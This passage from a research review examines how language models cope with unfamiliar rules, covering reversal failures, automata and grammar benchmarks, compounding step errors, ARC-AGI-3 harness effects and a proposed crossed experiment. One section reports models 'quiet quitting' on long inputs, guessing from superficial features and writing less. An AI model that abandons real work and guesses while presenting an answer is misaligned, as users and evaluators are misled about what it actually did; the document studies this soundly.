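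Lampinen and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on reversals and simple deductions from facts it had either read in the prompt or learned by fine-tuning. The model often generalized better from facts in the prompt. The results also qualify the reversal curse, because fine-tuning sometimes allowed reversals when the facts belonged to a larger body of related knowledge.

They narrowed the gap by having a model read the training facts in its prompt and write down what follows from them, then adding these inferences to the training data. For the example above, the new data might include "The composer of *Salt Lanterns* is Orla Venn", which follows the same order as the second question. This method uses the model's ability to reason from its prompt to supply inferences it didn't make after training on the facts alone. Adding more practice examples doesn't always narrow the gap. In the library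 experiment, a model memorized most of its training tasks but failed most new tasks for the same functions.

### Storing, retrieving and using

A model can give a wrong answer because it never stored the new information, didn't retrieve it at the right moment or used it wrongly. Only the third kind of failure is direct evidence about the model's reasoning.

The reversal curse is mainly a failure of retrieval. The trained model can complete the fact in one direction, so it has stored something, and it can use the same fact when it is in the prompt. One could also say that the model stored only a one-way link from the composer to the music. Either way, the mistake happens before the model reasons about the fact.

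The open models in the word-grid experiments also seem to have failed at retrieval, since the map was there during the walk but had faded by the time they needed it. The Gemini models could apply the rule perfectly once they had the coordinates, but they couldn't always work out the grid from the walk. This second failure comes closest to a failure to store the information, although turning a walk into a grid is itself reasoning.

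Dou and colleagues' labels show both of the other failures on CL-bench. GPT-5.1 ignored relevant parts of the context in 55.3% of its failed answers and misapplied them in 61.5%, and many answers did both. The weakest models ignored the context more often, in up to 66.3% of their failures, but misapplied it about as often as GPT-5.1 did. A list of requirements mostly helps with retrieval. GPT-5.1 could list nearly all the specifications, but it still failed almost 72% of the tasks when it had these lists, so retrieval was only part of its difficulty.

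The contradictory questions from Yamin and colleagues are the best candidates for a failure to use information the model has. The premise that heavy rain makes deserts expand is in the prompt, next to the question, and GPT-5 presumably learned in training that cacti grow in deserts. It often didn't combine the two, but a yes-or-no answer can't show whether it was unable to or didn't accept the premise.

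## Why a fair test of adaptability is hard to build

An experiment on adaptability needs a rule that is new to the model, a familiar version of the task that is just as hard, evidence that the model understood the new rule, and software that doesn't hinder the model. Most experiments so far lack at least one of these.

### How testers judge what is new

Whether a rule is new depends on the model being tested. A library released in March is new to a model whose training data ends in January, but may be familiar to one whose data ends in July. Companies rarely publish their training data, so testers depend on indirect evidence of what the data contains.

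The simplest evidence that a model hasn't seen something is a release date after its training cutoff. However, developers often discuss and preview changes long before a release, and a new function may closely resemble an old one. Testers can also count how many public code repositories use a library, but those counts miss textbooks and any practice code a company generated for training. Kadam's recall probe tests the model directly, but only on names.

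Testers can also define a large space of tasks and draw from it at random. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama, 2025) does this with finite automata. A finite automaton is a simple machine that reads one symbol at a time, and its next state depends only on that symbol and its current state. Some states are accepting, and the automaton's language is the set of strings that leave it in one of them.

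Their automata have three states and read the letters a, b and c. One of them counts a as 0, b as 1 and c as 2, and accepts a string if the total is a multiple of 3. In the prediction task, the model sees 30 letters. After each one comes a 1 if the automaton accepts the string so far and a 0 if it doesn't, and the model has to supply the last digit. Here is a shorter example:

```
b0 c1 a1 b0 b0 b?
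```

The running totals are 1, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 6, so the answer is 1. In the completion task, the model gets 30 accepted strings and has to finish another one.

The researchers compared the models with n-gram programs, which look for an earlier occurrence of the last few characters and predict whatever followed it. In the example, a program that looks only at the final "0b" predicts 0, because 0 followed "0b" before. Given a longer text, a program that looks at "0b0b" can learn that 1 always follows. The table shows accuracy in percent, without tools.

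| Solver | Prediction | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 68.9 | 53.3 |
| 4-gram program | 91.1 | 89.6 |
| 6-gram program | 93.5 | 91.7 |
| Search through all three-state automata | 96.4 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.7 | 73.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.9 | 82.8 |
| GPT-5 | 83.6 | 77.9 |
| GPT-5, told that a three-state automaton made the strings | 96.7 | 66.0 |
| GPT-5, given the puzzle as a house with coloured rooms | 96.6 | 87.5 |

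Gupta and colleagues conclude that language models have learned particular languages but no general theory of language. The last two rows weaken that conclusion. When the prompt described the kind of puzzle, GPT-5 did as well on the prediction task as a search through every possible automaton. It could find the rule, so its earlier errors came from lacking that description. The completion results are less clear, since one description helped and the other seems to have hurt. GPT-5 was also tested on only 30 automata, so differences of a few points could be chance. Still, a 4-gram program beat every model that got the bare prompt, and it had no information about automata either.

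Random sampling doesn't guarantee novelty here. By the researchers' count, there are only 78,786 three-state automata of this kind, and some of the languages they recognize, such as strings with an even number of a's, are textbook examples.

Petty, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RELIC*, drew from a far larger space. Their tasks use context-free grammars, which are lists of replacement rules like those that define the syntax of programming languages. This is a tiny one:

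```
S -> A B
B -> A B
A -> 't1'
B -> 't2'
```

A string belongs to the language if applying the rules to S can produce it. For example, "t1 t1 t2" belongs because S becomes A B, that B becomes another A B, and the resulting A A B becomes t1 t1 t2. The rules can't produce "t2 t1", so it doesn't belong. The model receives a grammar and a string and answers yes or no.

The benchmark has 200 grammars, the largest with hundreds of rules, and strings of up to 50 symbols. With so many possible combinations, a model has almost certainly never seen any of the test questions. Of eight models from 2025 or earlier, tested without tools, OpenAI's o3 did best, with 70.4%, where guessing would score 50%. GPT-4.1-mini scored 63.4%, o4-mini 59.2% and GPT-4.1 53.9%. Most models did well with small grammars and short strings, but all were close to chance on the largest grammars.

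Although RELIC's grammars are new, Petty and colleagues acknowledge that models may have learned methods for this type of problem in training. Success would then show only that a model can apply a known method to a new case. Failure may also have little to do with novelty, because larger problems take much more work. The number of steps in a standard parsing method grows with the size of the grammar and the cube of the string's length, so a string ten times as long takes about a thousand times as many steps. RELIC has no familiar grammars of the same size for comparison, so nobody can tell how much of the decline is due to the grammars being new.

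### Small errors over many steps

If a model gets each step of a solution right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ. The table shows this probability in percent.

| Steps | 99.9% per step | 99% per step | 95% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9 | 99 | 95 |
| 5 | 99.5 | 95 | 77 |
| 20 | 98 | 82 | 36 |
| 50 | 95 | 61 | 8 |
| 100 | 90 | 37 | 0.6 |

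A small drop in accuracy per step can look like a collapse on long problems. If a new rule lowers a model's accuracy from 99% to 95% per step, its score on 20-step problems falls from 82% to 36%, even though it still applies the rule correctly 19 times out of 20.

The accuracy per step can also be calculated from the score, by taking the nth root for a program of n steps. When operators swapped meanings in the longest PLSemanticsBench programs, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 69% to 26%. If each program took 190 steps, the median, a fall in accuracy from about 99.8% to 99.3% per step would be enough to explain this. The swap still mattered, because the error rate more than tripled, but a model that gets 99.3% of steps right has clearly learned the new rule.

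Real errors aren't always independent. A model may correct an earlier mistake, which makes its score fall more slowly as problems get longer. Or it may misread the rule at the start and get every step that uses it wrong. Testers can distinguish occasional slips from a misread rule by varying the length of the problems. If the model slips only occasionally, it will get nearly all one-step problems right, and each added step will lower its score by about the same proportion. If it has misread the rule, it will fail the one-step problems too.

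A model may also change its method as problems get longer. Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the written reasoning of the three GPT-4.1 models. The models often tried to apply the grammar's rules to short strings, but with longer ones they mostly guessed from irrelevant features, such as length. They also wrote less once the strings passed a certain length, although longer strings need more work. OpenAI hides the reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, but the length of that reasoning followed a similar curve, so Petty and colleagues infer that these models were guessing too. The paper calls this "quiet quitting".

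Accumulated small mistakes can't explain why the models wrote less. But their output peaked at about a tenth of the permitted length, so the test doesn't show how they would have done if they had continued.

### Checks on difficulty and understanding

A solvability check shows whether the prompt contains enough information to find the answer. For the automata, Gupta and colleagues wrote a program that tried every three-state automaton and kept those that fitted the prompt. It solved every completion task but only 96.4% of the prediction tasks, because the 29 digits are sometimes consistent with more than one answer. GPT-5's 96.7% is therefore about the best possible score on that task.

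It is hard to set the right difficulty for a comprehension check, such as asking for the next number in base 9. Passing a check that only requires copying a line of the prompt is little evidence of understanding, while a model that fails a check almost as hard as the task may have understood the rule but made a mistake applying it. Petty and colleagues instead trained two small Gemma 3 models on RELIC questions with their correct answers. The models didn't improve, and the researchers conclude that misunderstanding the question wasn't the main problem. This is reasonable for those two models, but the result is weak evidence about o3.

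A human baseline shows whether a change makes a task harder for people too. The result depends on who takes part, how long they have, whether they may use paper, and how the researchers summarize the scores. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games without instructions, has at least three human standards. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, states in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that people can solve 100% of the games. It also compares models with the median number of actions that human testers needed on each level. OpenAI estimates in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, because the scoring penalizes extra actions. A model that scores 50% could therefore be far below people or slightly above the average tester, depending on the standard.

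### Keeping only what a model got wrong

Some testers make sure a task is new by keeping only the items a model fails, as NovelAPIBench does. This can bias the results in several ways.

Luck can distort a test that uses only tasks the model has already failed. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of task 30% of the time. It will fail three attempts in a row with a probability of 0.7³, or 34%, so the filter will keep many of these tasks. When the researchers add documentation and test again, the model will solve about 30% of them even if the documentation is useless. Retesting without documentation measures this effect. In NovelAPIBench it must be small, since Qwen2.5-Coder-7B passed only 0.8% of the tasks without documentation.

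The filter also distorts comparisons between models. Two equally good models might each solve half of 100 tasks, with no connection between which ones they solve. If the testers keep only the 50 tasks that model A failed, A will score 0% and B about 50%.

Broken tasks are another problem. No model can solve them, so the filter always keeps them. If 5 of 100 tasks are broken and a model solves 90% of the others, about a third of the 14 or 15 tasks it fails will be broken. NovelAPIBench avoids most of this problem by requiring that another model solve each task.

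### ARC-AGI-3 and the software around the model

ARC-AGI-3 is part of a series of benchmarks that Chollet began in 2019. In the first two versions, a solver sees a few solved grid puzzles and has to infer the rule. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that people made each puzzle by hand around a different rule, and that solvers need only knowledge young children have, such as what an object is and how to count. ARC-AGI-3 instead uses turn-based games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting, so it tests whether a model can find new information as well as use it.

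The scores are percentages that compare a model's actions with people's. Anyone can play the public games, but ARC Prize doesn't publish the semi-private ones.

| Model (2026) | Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at release in March | Semi-private | Standard | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.5 | Semi-private | Standard | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Semi-private | Standard | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | Standard | 7.8 |
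| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Standard | 13.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | OpenAI's own | 38.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Standard | 62.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Provider Adapter | 99.9 |

The release score comes from the April revision of *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), and the next two come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

The Standard harness keeps a record of the moves and the model's visible replies. It deletes the model's private reasoning after every action and drops the oldest turns when the record gets too long. OpenAI found that this forced GPT-5.6 Sol to work out each game again on every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced old turns with a summary, the score on the public games almost tripled and the model wrote about a sixth as much. ARC Prize's Provider Adapter harness does much the same, using each company's own format.

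Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, isolated the effect of lost memory by having a model learn a fact early in a long task and later use it to choose one of ten options. He first checked that correct answers depended on the fact. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna answered correctly in all 160 trials when he repeated the fact next to the question, but in only 19 of 160 when he withheld it, which is close to guessing. He then varied what the harness kept and whether the model could look the fact up again.

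| Harness | Fact can be looked up | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | Yes | 200 of 200 | 198 of 200 |
| Keeps everything | No | 200 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| Drops old turns | Yes | 200 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| Drops old turns | No | 15 of 200 | 0 of 200 |

Claude scored zero because it declined to choose when it had lost the fact, while GPT-6 Luna mostly guessed. GPT-6 Luna's score rose from 7.5% to 28.5% with an added sentence inviting the model to write down anything it wanted to keep. It noted the fact in only 21.5% of the episodes, but it answered correctly in all of those.

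What a player learns about an ARC-AGI-3 game can be this kind of fact, because the player may not be able to see the same event twice. Lencevicius also broke down the 63-point gap between the two harnesses for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four of the games. Summarizing old turns closed 43% of the gap, or 86% with an added invitation to take notes. Returning the model's earlier reasoning to it, without that invitation, closed the whole gap. He ran each version only once per game, so these shares are rough.

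A model's score can depend heavily on the harness, which makes it hard to decide which score is fair. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two models used different harnesses. In the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The article also notes that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", far above its best score in the Standard harness.

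The headline still goes too far. The Provider Adapter only preserves what the model has already seen and worked out, and doesn't give it any rules. GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar harness from OpenAI and reached only 38.3% on the public games, so the harness alone can't account for Astra's result. Lencevicius's work with a Google model also suggests that rival developers can use the Provider Adapter, contrary to an objection reported in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

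The Provider Adapter seems the better test of whether a model can adapt, because a model that has to forget its conclusions after every move can't show how well it learns. The Standard harness is still useful for testing how a model performs when it can carry forward only what it writes down.

Testers also have to decide how much a harness may contribute. ARC Prize keeps harnesses built for its games off the official leaderboard. It lists their results separately and doesn't check them by default. Strands Agents, a maker of agent software, claims a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 in the company's own harness, apparently on the 25 public games. The agent stored its history in a log and wrote 734 scripts as it played. The result may be impressive for the whole system, but it isn't comparable with scores on the semi-private games. The boundary between model and harness also moves. *ARC-AGI-3*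 notes that step-by-step reasoning began as outside software around GPT-3 and later became part of OpenAI's o1.

In the same Standard harness, the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.50% in March to 62.7% in early September. If a paper written in spring had cited the benchmark as proof that language models can't learn an unfamiliar game, its evidence would have been out of date within six months. But ARC Prize doesn't regard Astra's result as proof of general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

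### What a model can do and what it does

Linguists distinguish what speakers know about their language (competence) from what they actually say (performance), which also depends on memory, tiredness and distraction. The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied this distinction to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). He argued that a machine's strange mistakes may come from limits on how it can show what it knows. He recommended fairer comparisons, in which researchers put the same limits on people and machines or give each a version of the task that suits it. For example, some classifiers mistake a patterned image for a household object, which people don't do. But when researchers asked people to guess which label a classifier had chosen, people did much better than chance, so part of the apparent difference came from asking people and machines different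 questions.

The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf made a similar argument about language models in *Anthropocentric bias and the possibility of artificial cognition* (2024). They describe auxiliary factors that can make a model fail even though it has the ability being tested. A test may require some additional skill or leave the model too little room to write out its reasoning, or another process inside the network may interfere. They add that researchers shouldn't dismiss a successful method merely because people would solve the problem differently.

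GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on the public games, where it scored 13.3%, clearly had an auxiliary cause. The harness kept deleting what the model had learned, so the score greatly understated how much it could learn about the games. GPT-5's errors with the automata may also have had an auxiliary cause, since a description of the puzzle removed nearly all of them in the prediction task.

This argument can excuse any failure, because someone can always suggest another hidden obstacle. The claim that the model has the ability then becomes impossible to refute. Researchers should therefore test an auxiliary explanation by naming the suspected obstacle in advance, removing it without giving away the answer, and seeing whether the model then succeeds. OpenAI's explanation passes most of this test, because changing the harness raised the score. The counting explanation for the shuffled alphabets passes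 less clearly, because the version of GPT-4 that could run code also wrote out its reasoning.

Some auxiliary causes are also part of adaptation. An agent that never opens the documentation has failed at something the test should measure.

### When success comes from familiarity

Success is also hard to interpret, because the model may have trained on something very similar to the test. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the ARC benchmarks, warns that recent gains may come mostly from huge quantities of artificial training puzzles. Developers don't disclose what they trained on, so outsiders can't check. On ARC-AGI-2, Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%, while the best system the survey lists from a competition with limited computing power scored 24%. The scores don't show whether that gap comes from more computation, more practice or better methods.

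Keeping the test puzzles secret stops a model from memorizing the answers, but developers can still produce thousands of similar puzzles for training, and a wide enough collection will contain most of the rules a puzzle designer is likely to invent. ARC-AGI-3 has the same weakness, because developers can learn from its public games what kind of game to expect.

How much this matters depends on what the model learned from its practice. The benchmark no longer serves its purpose if the model learned particular rules. But if it learned how to investigate an unfamiliar game, it has acquired much of the skill the benchmark is meant to measure, though it would rate lower on intelligence as Chollet defines it because of the experience it needed. ARC Prize observed that Astra wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking them. That looks more like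 a general method than a memory of particular games, but Astra could still have had a great deal of practice.

The two doubts together can make any result useless, because people who believe that models reason can blame every failure on an auxiliary cause, and people who don't can attribute every success to familiarity.

### Comparing versions instead of scores

Researchers who still find these tests informative reasonably reply that the evidence is the difference in scores between matched versions of a task. A model that tends to slip in long calculations should slip in base 10 as well as base 9, and a harness that deletes the model's notes should lower scores on both versions. Because these obstacles lower both scores, they can't explain why one is lower than the other. Whether or not the model "really" reasons, a drop between matched versions shows that its reliability depends on the familiar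 rule, which is useful to know.

This works only if the change doesn't add another obstacle. Shuffling the alphabet may have added one by making counting necessary. Comparing scores at the top or bottom of the scale can also mislead. If a model scores 100% on two versions, one may still be harder, and a longer test could reveal the difference.

The comparison also helps with hidden familiarity. Practice on similar problems can raise scores on both versions, but a model that depends on particular old rules should still do worse when a new rule contradicts them. An experiment with several kinds of rule can therefore show more than a test that only measures whether a model passes.

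### A crossed experiment

A better experiment could use a library containing the function clip from the beginning of the report and a few dozen similar functions. Each task is to write a short program using some of these functions. The testers prepare three versions of the library that perform the same operations, so a program needs the same steps in each version.

- In the standard version, the function is clip(x, low, high), as the model expects.
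- In the conflicting version, it is clip(x, high, low).
- In the plainly novel version, it is velm(x, p, q), where p is the upper limit and q the lower one.

The model attempts every task with and without documentation, and with and without a tool that runs code against the installed library. The table shows what each of the twelve conditions measures.

| Version | Neither | Documentation only | Tool only | Both |
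|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | What the model remembers | How hard the tasks are | Ordinary debugging | The best score to expect |
| Conflicting | Whether the change has leaked | Whether it can override a habit | Whether it notices that its habit is wrong | Whether testing corrects the habit |
| Plainly novel | Whether the new names have leaked | Whether it can apply a definition | Whether it can discover a rule by experiment | Whether testing corrects misreadings |

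Existing benchmarks cover parts of this table. PLSemanticsBench has all three kinds of rule but no tools, and NovelAPIBench varies the documentation but has no matching tasks with familiar functions.

These are the most informative patterns of results:

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| With documentation, all three versions score equally high | The model follows the definitions it is given, and its usual score doesn't depend on the old rules. |
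| With documentation, only the conflicting version scores low, and the wrong programs use the old argument order | The prior overrides the documentation. |
| With documentation, both altered versions score equally low and the standard one high | The model has trouble applying new definitions in general. |
| All versions score low, even with documentation and the tool | The tasks are too hard to show anything about adaptation. |
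| The altered versions score low with documentation alone and high with the tool as well | The model can correct its mistakes once it sees them, but doesn't avoid them. |
| With the tool alone, the novel version scores high and the conflicting one low | The model investigates when it knows it lacks information, but doesn't notice when its information is outdated. |
| An altered version scores high with neither | The new rule has leaked, or the model can guess it. |

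The case that may matter most in practice is when the model fails only on the conflicting version with the tool alone. If a program calls velm incorrectly, the model has no habit to rely on and good reason to experiment. But calling clip with the old argument order produces no error message, so the model will find the problem only if it checks the result.

The testers should also include programs of different lengths, to distinguish occasional slips from a misread rule, and record how many wrong answers follow the old rule. They should draw the changes at random for every round of testing, because published changes will soon end up in training data. A group of programmers should do the same tasks under the same conditions, with and without documentation.

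The experiment would also have to be fairly large. Testers would need about 200 tasks in each condition, or 2,400 answers from each model, to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 90% to 80% at the usual significance level. Using the same tasks in every condition would reduce that number somewhat, and testing several program lengths would increase it.
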